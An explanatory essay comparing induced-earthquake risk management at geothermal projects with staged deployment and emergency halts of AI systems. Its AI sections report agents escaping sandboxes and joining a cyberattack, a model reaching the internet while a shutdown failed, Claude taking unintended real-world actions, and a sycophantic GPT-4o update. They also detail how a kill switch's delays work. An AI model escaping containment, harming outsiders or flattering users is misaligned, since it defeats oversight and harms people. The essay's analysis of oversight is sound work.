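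One of the team's seismologists explains in induced.pl's *St1 Deep Heat project* how the plan changed. A computer located each tremor, estimated its magnitude and showed the injection engineers the results within five minutes. In the second stage, they pumped at around 90 megapascals for up to three days at a stretch. The tremors released energy faster and faster, until a series of amber-level ones put the injection on hold. The team noticed that the largest magnitude was rising with the total volume of water. If that trend continued, they could expect to reach the red level by the time they had injected the planned 20,000 cubic metres.

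They lowered the pressure in the third stage. In the fourth and fifth, they also pumped for shorter periods and rested for longer. The tremors dropped off quickly whenever they stopped pumping, so during each rest they could see fairly clearly what the last round of pumping had done. The largest earthquake, in the fourth stage, had a magnitude of 1.9. On the moment scale, it released about a sixtieth of the energy of Basel's largest earthquake, although they injected over one and a half times as much water. The work took 49 days instead of the 30 announced in St1's *Stimulation stage began at a geothermal site in Otaniemi*, probably in part because of the longer rests.

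It's hard to say how much of this success came from the adjustments, because there was no second well where engineers continued without them. *The Bound Growth of Induced Earthquakes Could De-risk Hydraulic Fracturing* classifies the earthquakes in all five stages as capped, including those before the team changed its approach, so the rock may be part of the explanation. In GFZ's *Improved risk management for geothermal systems*, Grzegorz Kwiatek, who led the study of the injection, recommends the method to other projects but warns that the numbers don't transfer directly to other geological settings.

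The project also failed at its main purpose. According to Kukkonen and colleagues, the injection made the rock roughly 20 times better at conducting water, but the fractures gradually closed again once the pressure fell. They blame the high stresses at that depth, not the cautious pumping. Completing five stages safely had not shown that the reservoir would work, and St1 did not continue with the enhanced geothermal system.

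### One well, many short sections

Basel's failure prompted engineers to develop a gentler method, according to the Bundesamt für Energie. They divide the well with rubber seals, called packers, and pressurize one short section at a time. Geo-Energie Suisse, the company behind the Haute-Sorne project in the Jura, helped test the method.

In the seismogenic-index formula, only the total volume injected matters, so ten injections of 1,150 cubic metres carry the same risk as one of 11,500. Injecting in stages would then be safer only because operators could stop early or skip a bad section.

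But the volume of each injection may cap the size of its earthquakes. In one theory, the largest possible seismic moment, from which moment magnitude is calculated, is proportional to the volume injected. A section that gets a tenth of the water then has a cap about 0.67 magnitude units lower. In a rival theory, the largest moment grows with the volume to the power 1.5, so the same reduction in water lowers the cap by one unit.

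*The Bound Growth* compares these theories with the records of four projects that worked in stages. Two were shale gas wells at Preston New Road, near Blackpool, England.

| Project | Water injected | Stages | Largest earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2006 | 11,500 m³ | One continuous injection | Mw 3.1 (ML 3.4) |
| Helsinki, 2018 | 18,200 m³ | 5 | Mw 1.9 |
| Preston New Road, first well, 2018 | 4,200 m³ | 17 of 41 planned | ML 1.6 |
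| Preston New Road, second well, 2019 | 2,500 m³ | 7 of 47 planned | ML 2.9 |
| Utah FORGE, 2022 and 2024 | 18,500 m³ | 10 | Mw 1.8 |

Of the four staged projects, the second English well received the least water and had the largest earthquake. The operator went ahead with it because the first English well had gone well. The second well's first three stages caused only moderate tremors, and the earthquakes at its western end were much smaller than their number would suggest. At the eastern end, the water reactivated a fault. The largest earthquake, ML 2.9, struck more than 72 hours after the seventh stage, and the operator never pumped the remaining 40 stages.

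Utah FORGE is the best example of stages that each had a purpose. *Lessons from Utah FORGE for Seismic Monitoring of Engineered Geothermal Systems* (Pankow, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) lists a question for each operation. In 2019 the team wanted to know whether they could create fractures and detect the tremors. They ran three stages in 2022 to learn where to drill the second well. After drilling it in 2023, they tested whether water could flow between the two wells. They did not try to build a reservoir of commercial size until April 2024, when, according to Utah FORGE, they treated eight sections of the first well and four of the second over two weeks. That August they circulated water for a month to learn how much of it they could recover.

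Nearly every step changed what the team did next. In the first six sections of the injection well, the largest earthquakes were 0.4 to 1.3 magnitude units smaller than expected from the number of earthquakes. This cap on magnitude disappeared in the last four sections, where a model without a cap fitted the data about 50 times better than the best model with one. No earthquake did any harm, but extrapolating from the first six sections would have given wrong predictions for the last four.

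The bigger surprise was that fractures grew by three kilometres during and just after the month of circulation, as Pankow, Dyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Seismic Monitoring for the Multi-Month Circulation at the Utah Frontier Observatory*. They have since added new triggers to the traffic light, including one for tremors that migrate 500 metres in a day, and planned a test of more than three months from spring 2026. The earlier stimulations had lasted days or weeks, so they gave little indication of what months of steady flow would do.

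### A quiet first well

Next to Utah FORGE, the American company Fervo Energy is building Cape Station, a commercial plant that uses the same approach on a much larger scale. In *Evidence of Direct Fluid Connections between Hydraulic Fractures and Pre-existing Faults*, Kim, Dunham and colleagues (2026) studied three of its wells and a fault that crosses them. They estimate that the fault originally needed a pressure rise of 7 to 18 megapascals to slip. When engineers treated the first well, leaking water raised the pressure at a nearby gauge by about 20 megapascals, which was enough to bring the fault to the point of failure but produced hardly any earthquakes.

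Later the engineers treated another well, and its fractures apparently broke into the fault. The pressure jumped again, much faster than before, and the fault slipped. Part of the fault slipped without shaking, and that movement probably bent the steel casing of a third well. An inspector who judged the first well by its tremors would have called it harmless, even though it had prepared the fault for the later slip.

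Fervo has since sped up. In the first quarter of 2026, it treated six wells on one site at once, which let it complete more stages per day (Fervo Energy, 2026). Fervo announced that the plant's first unit began commercial operation on 30 September, with a net output of 33 megawatts. The largest earthquake that Pankow and colleagues mention at the site had a magnitude of 2.7, on 9 December 2025, and nobody reported feeling it. This is a good record so far, though *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone* (Patel, 2026) points to technical, economic and operational problems that the industry has to solve before it can scale up. Treating six wells together saves money, but it also makes it harder to tell which well caused a change in pressure and leaves less time to react before the next stage.

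### What a clean stage proves

After n clean tests, an AI model's failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n, and a short calculation shows why. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run one time in twenty, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is p ≈ 3/n.

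After 30,000 clean tests, the true failure rate may still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that would be 100,000 failures a day. To get the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests, which in practice means letting people use the model.

Scaling up in stages makes this less reckless. If n uses pass without a failure and the next stage is k times as large, the same limit allows up to about 3k failures in that stage on average. That is 6 failures for a doubling and 30 for a tenfold increase, however large n is. The size of each step should therefore depend on how many failures people could tolerate. Going from a thousand uses a day to a billion takes six tenfold steps or about twenty doublings. With two weeks of monitoring at each step, the tenfold steps take 12 weeks and the doublings take about 40.

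Scaling up in stages doesn't work when even one failure would be intolerable. To keep the expected number of failures below 0.01, the next stage would have to be 1/300 the size of the previous one, so the deployment couldn't grow.

The calculation also depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the 30,000 tests are really 300 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the model treats all the versions of a question alike. Then there are only 300 independent tests, and the limit rises to 1 in 100, or 10 million failures a day.

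Users don't choose their prompts at random. Someone who wants to get round a safeguard will try one phrase after another, and may post the one that works. A failure that occurred once in a billion uses could then happen thousands of times the next day, although the model hasn't changed. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety once the developer gives the model new tools, just as the first well's quiet record at Cape Station was little evidence of safety once engineers treated another well.

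### Staged releases of AI

Utah has approved a pilot with unusually explicit stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on a physician checks a weekly sample.

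By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without a serious mistake are compatible with a rate as high as 3 per cent, and 500 with a rate as high as 0.6 per cent. A bad reaction that affects one patient in a thousand has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 500. These numbers would be alarming if the AI prescribed heart drugs, but it can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to correct. Patients in the first stage are also protected because the physician sees each prescription before it takes effect. This protection may weaken later, when a reviewer who has agreed with the AI 500 times stops looking closely.

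OpenAI has put gates, which are decision points with conditions for going further, between research, use by its own staff and public release. Each move requires a review, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), which followed a pause in training the company's most capable models. The last step is still a very large increase in use. If 5,000 employees each used a model 100 times a day for 30 days, they would use it 15 million times. A public service with a billion uses a day would pass that total in about 22 minutes. If nobody noticed a failure among the 15 million uses, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 5 million, or up to 200 failures a day after release. That limit is far lower than 30,000 tests could establish, but employees of an AI company probably ask for different things from the general public, and few of them are trying to commit fraud.

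For some risks, the early stage of staff use is also less safe than it appears. If the worry is that a model will tamper with its successor, the internal stage may be the most dangerous one, because only employees can give the model access to the company's own code.

Anthropic staged its November 2026 release by type of user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This limits how many people could misuse the version with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic learns less about misuse than it would from a normal trial, because the applicants it approves are the people least likely to attempt any, so their good behaviour would be poor evidence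 for opening Mythos to everyone.

As early as 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages, publishing four sizes between February and November and looking for misuse along the way. Because it published the weights each time, it could not undo a release. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can return to the previous stage, which makes a large step less risky.

### Harms that a small stage misses

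Staging works best for harms that are fairly common, show up quickly and grow in proportion to use. If a shop's model gives wrong refunds to one customer in 500, the fault will appear in the first week, and the shop can correct it before it reaches most customers.

Effects that depend on how many others use the same model are harder. Suppose several trading programs run on one model, and each sale pushes the price down enough to trigger r further sales by the others. The first sale then leads to 1/(1 − r) sales in total. If r is twice the model's share of the market, the total goes like this:

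| Share of the market | Sales for each original sale |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 50% | No limit |

A regulator who measured the extra sales at 5, 10 and 20 per cent could work out that r had gone from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, and project that it would reach 1 at 50 per cent. A regulator who looked only for crashes would see none at those stages and might well approve 50. The Helsinki team made a similar projection when they extended the trend in earthquake magnitudes to the full volume of water. Scaling up in small stages can warn of a threshold if something measurable changes before the threshold is reached and somebody knows what to measure.

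The early stages may produce nothing to plot. A fault two kilometres from a well shows no sign of trouble until the pressure reaches it, and criminals may ignore a weak model until a new version is good enough to be worth their time. In such cases, ten stages without incident below the threshold are almost no evidence about the eleventh.

A developer that first offers hiring software to 1 per cent of employers across a country will not learn what happens when every employer uses it. It could find out with far fewer users by offering the software to every employer in one town. The test would be imperfect, since people can look for work in the next town. If it went badly, it would be hard on the residents, who would have good reason to want a say beforehand.

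Almost any schedule of stages is too short to catch harms that develop slowly. If relying on a model erodes a skill over three years, neither a two-week stage nor a six-month one will reveal it. By the time the loss was measured, nearly everyone might be using later models with the same effect.

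## Ordering the stop

On 8 December 2006 the engineers at Basel took eight and a half hours to reach a full stop after the first alert. They began to release pressure from the well seven hours after the stop, when the damaging earthquake had already happened.

| UTC | Time in Basel | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:06 | 04:06 | Earthquake of ML 2.6; yellow alert |
| 04:04 | 05:04 | Engineers reduce the flow |
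| 11:34 | 12:34 | Orange alert; engineers stop the pumps and close the well |
| 15:46 | 16:46 | Earthquake of ML 2.7 |
| 16:48 | 17:48 | Earthquake of ML 3.4 |
| 18:46 | 19:46 | Engineers open the well and water flows back out |

Ladner and colleagues time the largest earthquake at 16:48 UTC (17:48 in Basel). They say the well was closed at 11:32, two minutes earlier than in other accounts. Some accounts give 03:06 as a local time, but they list it in the same sequence as the 16:48 earthquake, so it is probably UTC too. If it was local time, the engineers took nine and a half hours to stop.

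### Stricter than the table

The ML 2.6 earthquake shook the ground at 0.55 mm/s, just above the limit for a yellow alert. A yellow alert only required the engineers not to pump any faster, but they cut the flow. The shaking had also exceeded the building permit's night-time limit of 0.3 mm/s, and the cut satisfied the permit. The engineers still took 58 minutes to make it, although IWB had told every household that the operator would react immediately if people felt a tremor.

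More tremors above ML 2.0 followed that morning. None was larger than the first, so the table still didn't require a stop. The engineers raised the alert to orange anyway and turned off the pumps.

Under an orange alert, the team could pump slowly, stop the pumps or let water out, as long as the pressure came down. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team set the slow pumping rate and the target pressure each day in a new plan for the next 48 hours. On 8 December they stopped the pumps and closed the well, a step called shut-in. Water in a closed well can escape only into the rock, so the pressure falls slowly and some of the pressure spreads outwards. In a bleed-off, the engineers open the well and the water flows back up.

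Shutting in a well is normal practice. Engineers can tell how easily water flows through the rock by watching how fast the pressure falls, and they can resume later without rebuilding all the pressure. They also avoid handling a large amount of hot, dirty water at the surface, which is difficult 80 metres from a block of flats.

Under the alert table, the operators had no reason to change their minds that afternoon. The ML 2.7 earthquake was the largest so far, but it still counted as orange, and the pumps were already off. They had to open the well fully only on a red alert. The first red reading was the ML 3.4 earthquake itself, 62 minutes later. The operators then took almost two hours to open the well, and IWB posted its notice to worried residents before they had opened it.

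### Whether an earlier stop would have helped

The pumps injected at most about 1,900 cubic metres of water between the first alert and the stop, a sixth of the total. That figure assumes the peak flow of 3,750 litres a minute, and the true amount was smaller because the engineers had cut the flow. With the seismogenic-index formula, leaving out that sixth lowers the chance of an earthquake of Mw 3.1 or more from 17 to 14 per cent, or from 31 to 26 per cent with the higher index. On this estimate, an immediate stop would have reduced the risk a little, but most of it came from water injected before the first alert.

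The experts consulted after the earthquake were more pessimistic. In *Stellungnahme zum Bericht der Geopower Basel AG*, Huggenberger reports that they expected a magnitude 3.4 earthquake whether the engineers had injected more gently or harder for a shorter time. According to Huggenberger, one of them, Evans, had favoured a stronger but shorter injection. The team had raised the pressure slowly to protect the steel lining of the well where the cement behind it might not hold. The experts' conclusion was a judgement rather than a calculation, and Huggenberger gives no probabilities.

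He also explains why the timing of the stop might matter so little. Close to the well, high pressure opens cracks directly. Farther away, a small, delayed rise in pressure can be enough to make a fault slip, whether or not the pumps are still running. Huggenberger calls this the main reason why a traffic light system can only partly control the tremors.

The case for an immediate bleed-off is better, because opening the well would have relieved the pressure as well as stopping the supply of water. Lower pore pressure lets the rock clamp the fault again. The injection had also made the fractures far better at conducting water, so the water could leave more easily than it had entered. The largest earthquake struck while the well was still closed, and after the engineers opened it, no other earthquake above ML 3 occurred for four weeks. But tremors die down after any injection, so those four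 weeks are weak evidence that opening the well helped, and three more earthquakes above ML 3 came later.

A drop in pressure would also have had little time to spread. In the simplest model, it spreads from the well just as the rise did, over a distance that grows with the square root of time. The rise had six days to spread. If the engineers had opened the well when they stopped the pumps, the drop would have had about five hours before the ML 3.4 earthquake, enough to cover a fifth of the distance the rise had covered. If they had opened it at the first alert, the drop would have covered about a third. Opening the well could therefore have relieved a fault near it in time, but probably not one at the edge of the reservoir, unless the newly opened fractures carried the drop much faster.

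Opening the well at 03:06 would probably have made the earthquake less likely, but neither the physics nor the expert opinion supports a stronger claim. The engineers could not have known which fault would slip. A rule requiring a bleed-off with every stop would have meant losing some data and some pressure, but they could have justified it in advance without predicting any particular earthquake.

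### Who could give the order

Under the operator's procedure, the Swiss Seismological Service sent each tremor's magnitude and ground velocity to the project's control room in Pratteln, a town outside Basel, and staff there then called the drilling supervisor. The chart that Ladner and colleagues reproduce also includes the project management, the public relations manager, the police and the media. It lists the response for each alert level, but it doesn't show who made the final decision when the table allowed more than one action.

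The canton was not part of this chain, although its permit gave it a say over the vibrations. Huggenberger received the alerts but had no authority to instruct the operator. The project's advisory board met on 3 and 18 December, so the experts who might have argued for opening the well were probably not present on the 8th.

The canton took part in the decision on the longer stop. By early 2007 the project was officially suspended while the canton and Geopower considered its future, according to Swissinfo's *Geothermal project lands in hot water*. A spokesman for the public works department said the authorities had decided "not to take a decision". They thought it was too early either to abandon the project or to restart it.

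Money weighed on both decisions. Swissinfo reports that the project had already spent 56 million of its 80 million francs, and puts the canton's contribution at 32 million, which presumably includes the money from IWB. The backers could not recover any of the 56 million, so it should not have counted as a reason to go on. But such spending is hard to ignore, partly because it makes the remaining cost look small. For another 24 million francs the backers could hope to have a power station, and without it they would have only boreholes.

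On the day itself, there was a financial reason to stop early, since a damaging earthquake could ruin the whole investment. If the unfinished plant was worth the 56 million francs it had cost, and damage to houses came to 7 million, the total loss would be 63 million. Lowering the chance of such an earthquake by 3 or 4 percentage points by stopping at the first alert would then have been worth roughly 2 million francs on average. Half a day's delay would hardly have cost that much. The pumping between the first alert and the stop also amounted to less than 5 per cent of the planned programme.

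This calculation only works if a stop means a delay and the engineers don't pump in the same water the next day. It is quite different if they feared that stopping would end the project. They had some reason to fear this, since Huggenberger reported in January that the interrupted injection had opened too few fractures for a usable reservoir. Neither his opinion nor the operator's slides mention money as a cause of the delay, though one wouldn't expect either document to.

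### Five AI halts

AI developers have halted parts of their work several times since 2025, and in one case a government ordered the halt.

| Halt | Trigger | Who decided | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily | OpenAI | The update, for everyone using ChatGPT | Permanent; restoring the old version took about a day |
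| OpenAI's first training pause, announced August 2026 | AI agents attacked another company; a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking | OpenAI | One kind of training, for models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | A model under test reached the internet | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
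| Anthropic's evaluations, October 2026 | Claude took unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | From October |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Driverless cars entered a closed construction area | California, then Waymo | Freeways in California, then nationwide | From 11 November |

OpenAI first paused training after an incident in July. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI tests them in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents found a way out, and that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July.

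OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate halt to research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company reviewed these runs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models through scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August.

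The halt was much narrower than "OpenAI stopped training" suggests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause. In Basel, Geopower had no competitor drilling nearby, so it could stop without falling behind a rival.

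OpenAI had also made a broader-sounding promise to "halt further development" if a model reached its critical risk level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). But the promise was voluntary, and the halt would last only until the company had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It then required its strictest security for work on Astra. Many training runs and tests waited until they met that standard, while others went ahead.

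Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This may be suitable for deciding whether to release a model next month, but it is far too slow for stopping a model that is breaking into a website. Waiting for the canton to decide whether to stop the pumps at Basel would also have been too slow.

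The Waymo ban is the only one of the five ordered by someone outside the company. California's attorney general is trying to add another kind of outside authority, a court order. In November the state sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from test environments and asked the court to require safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### From the alarm to the switch

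OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model that was supposed to be offline sent queries to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

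The company had announced a stricter rule a month earlier. If its monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they would page the safety, security and research teams, who had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were "expected to pause the activity". If this alert was serious enough for the rule to apply, the model ran about two hours longer than it allowed.

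Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the person who acknowledged the alert didn't check that the run had ended. They may have trusted the automatic shutdown, or paging three teams at once may have led each team to assume that another would act. A rule can avoid the second problem by naming one person on each shift who must confirm the stop, and a deputy who takes over if that person doesn't answer within a few minutes. Basel's drilling supervisor had nearly this role, but the supervisor's duties were unclear once the pumps were off.

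In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a better switch, a central system that tracks the model jobs in the company's research and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps. A monitor sends the system the number of the job that has to stop. When the job next tries to run the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks it if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date.

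Thirty-five seconds is more than 250 times shorter than two and a half hours, but it can still be a long time for a large group of agents. If 300 agents each take one action a second, they take 10,500 actions before the last one stops.

The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. Under the August rule, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and the teams then had another 30 minutes to judge it. A case that needs human judgment could therefore take an hour before the switch is used. EconoTimes reports that the system now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, which removes the human delay for that one event. At Basel, too, turning off the pumps was quick, and deciding to do it took most of the eight and a half hours.

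Control Room fails closed, which means that if it breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the models it covers can't produce any output until it is working again. Stopping the pumps at Basel did not make the well safe in this way, because the pressure stayed in the rock. An equivalent feature would have been useful there, such as a well that opened by itself whenever the pumps stopped, with a tank ready to take the water. A halted model can't take any more actions, but messages it has already sent and files it has already copied remain where they are.

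All this costs money even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company says the stricter security also caused great cost and delays to its research. A smaller developer might find that hard to match.

### Acting before anyone has proved the cause

Basel's rule did not require proof that the injection had caused a tremor, which was one of its best features. The cantonal government did not accept the connection until the end of January, so waiting for official agreement would have delayed the stop by more than seven weeks. At Pohang, injection continued after earlier tremors, and the damaging earthquake followed.

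OpenAI's 30-minute rule goes further, because the people who want to continue have to show that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as an instruction to pause immediately, which is a little firmer than the company's own wording, but doubt leads to a stop under both versions.

If a pause costs C and the harm it would prevent costs H, the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is greater than C/H. Suppose that interrupting a training run wastes $10,000 of computing, and that an escaped agent might do $10 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape exceeds one in a thousand, so the team would be right to stop even for alarms that nearly always turned out to be false. If the pause instead disabled a service that hospitals rely on, C would be far larger, and the team would need stronger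 evidence to justify it.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that California acted before anyone was hurt. Several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall than comparable human drivers. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car behaves when the police have closed the road, and the state could treat that situation separately.

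Anthropic's halt was preventive too, although it came late. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) judges that Claude's actions had minimal impact, but the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those that had not gone wrong. The false tip to the Philadelphia police dated from July, so the evaluations had continued with internet access for months after the problem began.

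The GPT-4o update shows how easily people can dismiss a warning without a number. OpenAI later explained that, before release, some of its expert testers had found the new version's behaviour slightly off. Other tests, including trials with a small group of users, looked good, and the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

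Basel's column for the public's response was meant to catch this sort of evidence, but it depended on an engineer taking it seriously. A developer could give its testers more say by letting any two of them delay a release for a few days without having to prove their case. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, when it paused its staff's access to a model built for very long tasks after they saw new kinds of failure that the tests before internal use had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

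### Something to fall back on

Nobody in Basel lost heating or electricity on 8 December, because the plant had not yet supplied any. Stopping an AI system is often harder, since people may depend on it by the time a fault appears. OpenAI's research halts were easy in this respect and mainly delayed work. Control Room covers only research jobs, and the company takes down its public products separately. If a similar switch on a public service broke and stopped the service by default, it would cut off every user at once.

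OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update with little disruption because it could restore the previous version. Users kept a working service throughout, although the company took about a day over the change to avoid causing new faults. A rollback works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same problem. If the fault goes back several versions, restoring last month's model leaves it in place while appearing to address it.

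Waymo limited its halt by place. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so most passengers could still travel, if sometimes more slowly. An AI developer can limit a halt by function, turning off a model's access to the internet or to payments while leaving it able to answer questions. The developer has to build separate controls for these functions beforehand, or in an emergency it will only be able to leave the whole model running or shut it down.

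Companies that use a model also need to prepare for a halt. Suppose a model answers 10,000 customer enquiries a day for an insurance company, which has kept enough staff to handle 1,000. A three-day halt leaves 27,000 people waiting, and the managers will press the developer to turn the model back on, whatever the safety team thinks. With enough staff to handle 4,000 a day, the company could deal with the urgent cases and leave the rest until later. It can find out whether it has enough staff by switching the model off for an afternoon, at a time it chooses.

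## Harm that continues after the stop

After the well was opened, three earthquakes above ML 3 struck Basel, on 6 January 2007 (ML 3.1), 16 January (ML 3.2) and 2 February (ML 3.3), according to Prime News' *Arbeiten im IWB-Bohrloch* (2026). The last came eight weeks after the stop and was nearly as large as the 8 December earthquake. The city's utility was still working on the well in 2026.

### Why the rock kept slipping

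Trailing earthquakes happen partly because pressure takes time to spread. After the pumps stop, pressure falls near the well but keeps rising farther out, where it can make a fault slip days or months later.

Shapiro, Huenges and Borm (1997) used the earthquakes from an injection at KTB, a deep research borehole in Germany, to estimate how easily water moves through the rock there. The relation that seismologists now use for this is

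r = √(4πDt)

- r is the distance from the well, in metres, that the leading edge of the pressure rise has reached.
- t is the time since the injection began, in seconds.
- D is the hydraulic diffusivity of the rock, in square metres per second, which measures how quickly pressure spreads through it.

D is the permeability of the rock divided by the viscosity of the water and by the rock's storage, which is how much extra water the rock takes up as the pressure rises. *Poroelastic stress relaxation, slip stress transfer and friction weakening controlled post-injection seismicity* (Boyet, De Simone and colleagues, 2023) gives Basel's granite a permeability of 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ square metres. With typical values for water at 190 °C and for the storage of granite, D is about 0.03. But the tremors had spread about a kilometre from the well in six days, which suggests a higher D of about 0.15.

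| Time since the injection began | Distance if D = 0.03 m²/s | Distance if D = 0.15 m²/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 180 m | 400 m |
| 1 month | 1.0 km | 2.2 km |
| 1 year | 3.4 km | 7.7 km |

The higher value is probably better for the fractured rock, because water flows more easily along faults. In the model, the faults conduct water about 3,000 times as well as the granite between them. But with either value, the distances for a year are too large for Basel. The formula assumes that the pressure at the well stays high, but the engineers released it after six days. A pressure rise also weakens as it spreads through more rock.

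Spreading pressure only partly explains why the earthquakes continued. Boyet and colleagues simulated seven faults in a horizontal slice of rock at the depth of the injection. The injected water made the rock swell and press on faults that the water hadn't reached. This pushed some faults towards slipping and held others in place, depending on their direction. When the injection ended, the squeeze relaxed almost at once, and some of the faults it had been holding slipped. Each slip also shifted load onto neighbouring faults.

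In the simulation, the seven faults slipped when the pressure rose only 1 to 8 MPa above the natural 45 MPa at that depth. That increase was far smaller than the 29.6 MPa that the pumps had produced at the top of the well.

The simulated faults mostly slipped when the real ones did, though partly because the team had adjusted each fault's friction to match. The most important earthquake, the ML 3.4, is an exception. Its fault slips during the injection in the simulation, but the real earthquake came five hours after the injection ended, so the model explains it less well than it explains late earthquakes in general.

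Boyet, De Simone and colleagues write in *Triggering Mechanisms of Post-Injection Induced Seismicity Using The Enhanced Geothermal System* that an abrupt shut-in can itself make a fault slip. They hope that a better understanding will lead to safer ways of closing a well. Opening the well immediately lets water out quickly, which makes nearby faults more stable but may also remove the compression that was holding more distant ones in place. Reducing the flow gradually would avoid a sudden change, but the engineers would have to pump in more water in the meantime.

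### Up to sixty years of tremors

Bachmann and colleagues found that the tremors died away according to the Omori–Utsu law, which also describes the aftershocks of natural earthquakes:

n(t) = K / (t + c)^p

Here n is the number of tremors per day, t is the time since the injection stopped, and K, c and p are constants fitted to the data. When p is close to 1, as it often is, the rate after 100 days is about a tenth of the rate after 10 days, and another tenfold drop takes until day 1,000. Most of the decline therefore happens in the first weeks, and the remainder takes years. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the rock under Basel would take 31 years to return to its natural level of activity after the six-day injection, with a range of 17 to 60 years, which puts the end between 2023 and 2066.

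The well stayed mostly open until April 2011. By then 4,330 of the 11,500 cubic metres of water had flowed back out, in bursts, and about 7,200 remained in the granite. The Gesundheitsdepartement des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *Fact Sheet zur Medienmitteilung vom 29. März 2017* (2017) compares the remainder to seven seconds' flow of the Rhine. This small volume is a poor guide to the danger, which depends on the water pressure and on which faults that pressure reaches.

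From June 2008 until late 2012, the Swiss Seismological Service detected no tremors near the well. Its automatic system could miss tremors below about ML 0.9, so some small ones may have occurred. But anyone looking at the records in 2010 would have thought the problem was nearly over.

### Fifty bar or no safe limit

In 2010 Geopower asked the canton for permission to dismantle the installation and close the top of the well. The canton had the request reviewed twice, by a consultancy called Q-Con and by the Seismological Service. According to Wiemer and colleagues, all three parties expected the pressure at the top of the closed well to rise to between 12 and 17 bar over the following months, and occasional small tremors to continue.

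Opinions differed on whether the rising pressure would cause more tremors. Geopower expected no increase as long as the pressure stayed below 50 bar, and Q-Con more or less agreed. Their expectation relied on the Kaiser effect, in which rock that has already been under load tends to stay seismically quiet until the load exceeds its previous maximum. The injection had reached 296 bar, so 50 bar seemed to leave a wide margin.

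The Seismological Service warned that there was no objectively justifiable pressure threshold below which induced earthquakes were impossible in the outer part of the reservoir, where most of the tremors since the injection had occurred. The Kaiser effect does not protect rock that has never been under much pressure. Close to the well, 50 bar was far below the previous maximum, but a fault at the edge of the reservoir might never have experienced more than a few bar, so even a small rise could exceed its previous maximum.

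The canton approved the closure on condition that the monitoring continued and that the well would be reopened if the tremors increased. Geopower closed the well on 13 April 2011. The pressure rose much more slowly than expected, and the tremors returned when it reached only 4 to 5 bar. Seven of them, between ML 0.9 and 1.8, occurred in 2012 and 2013, and nobody felt them.

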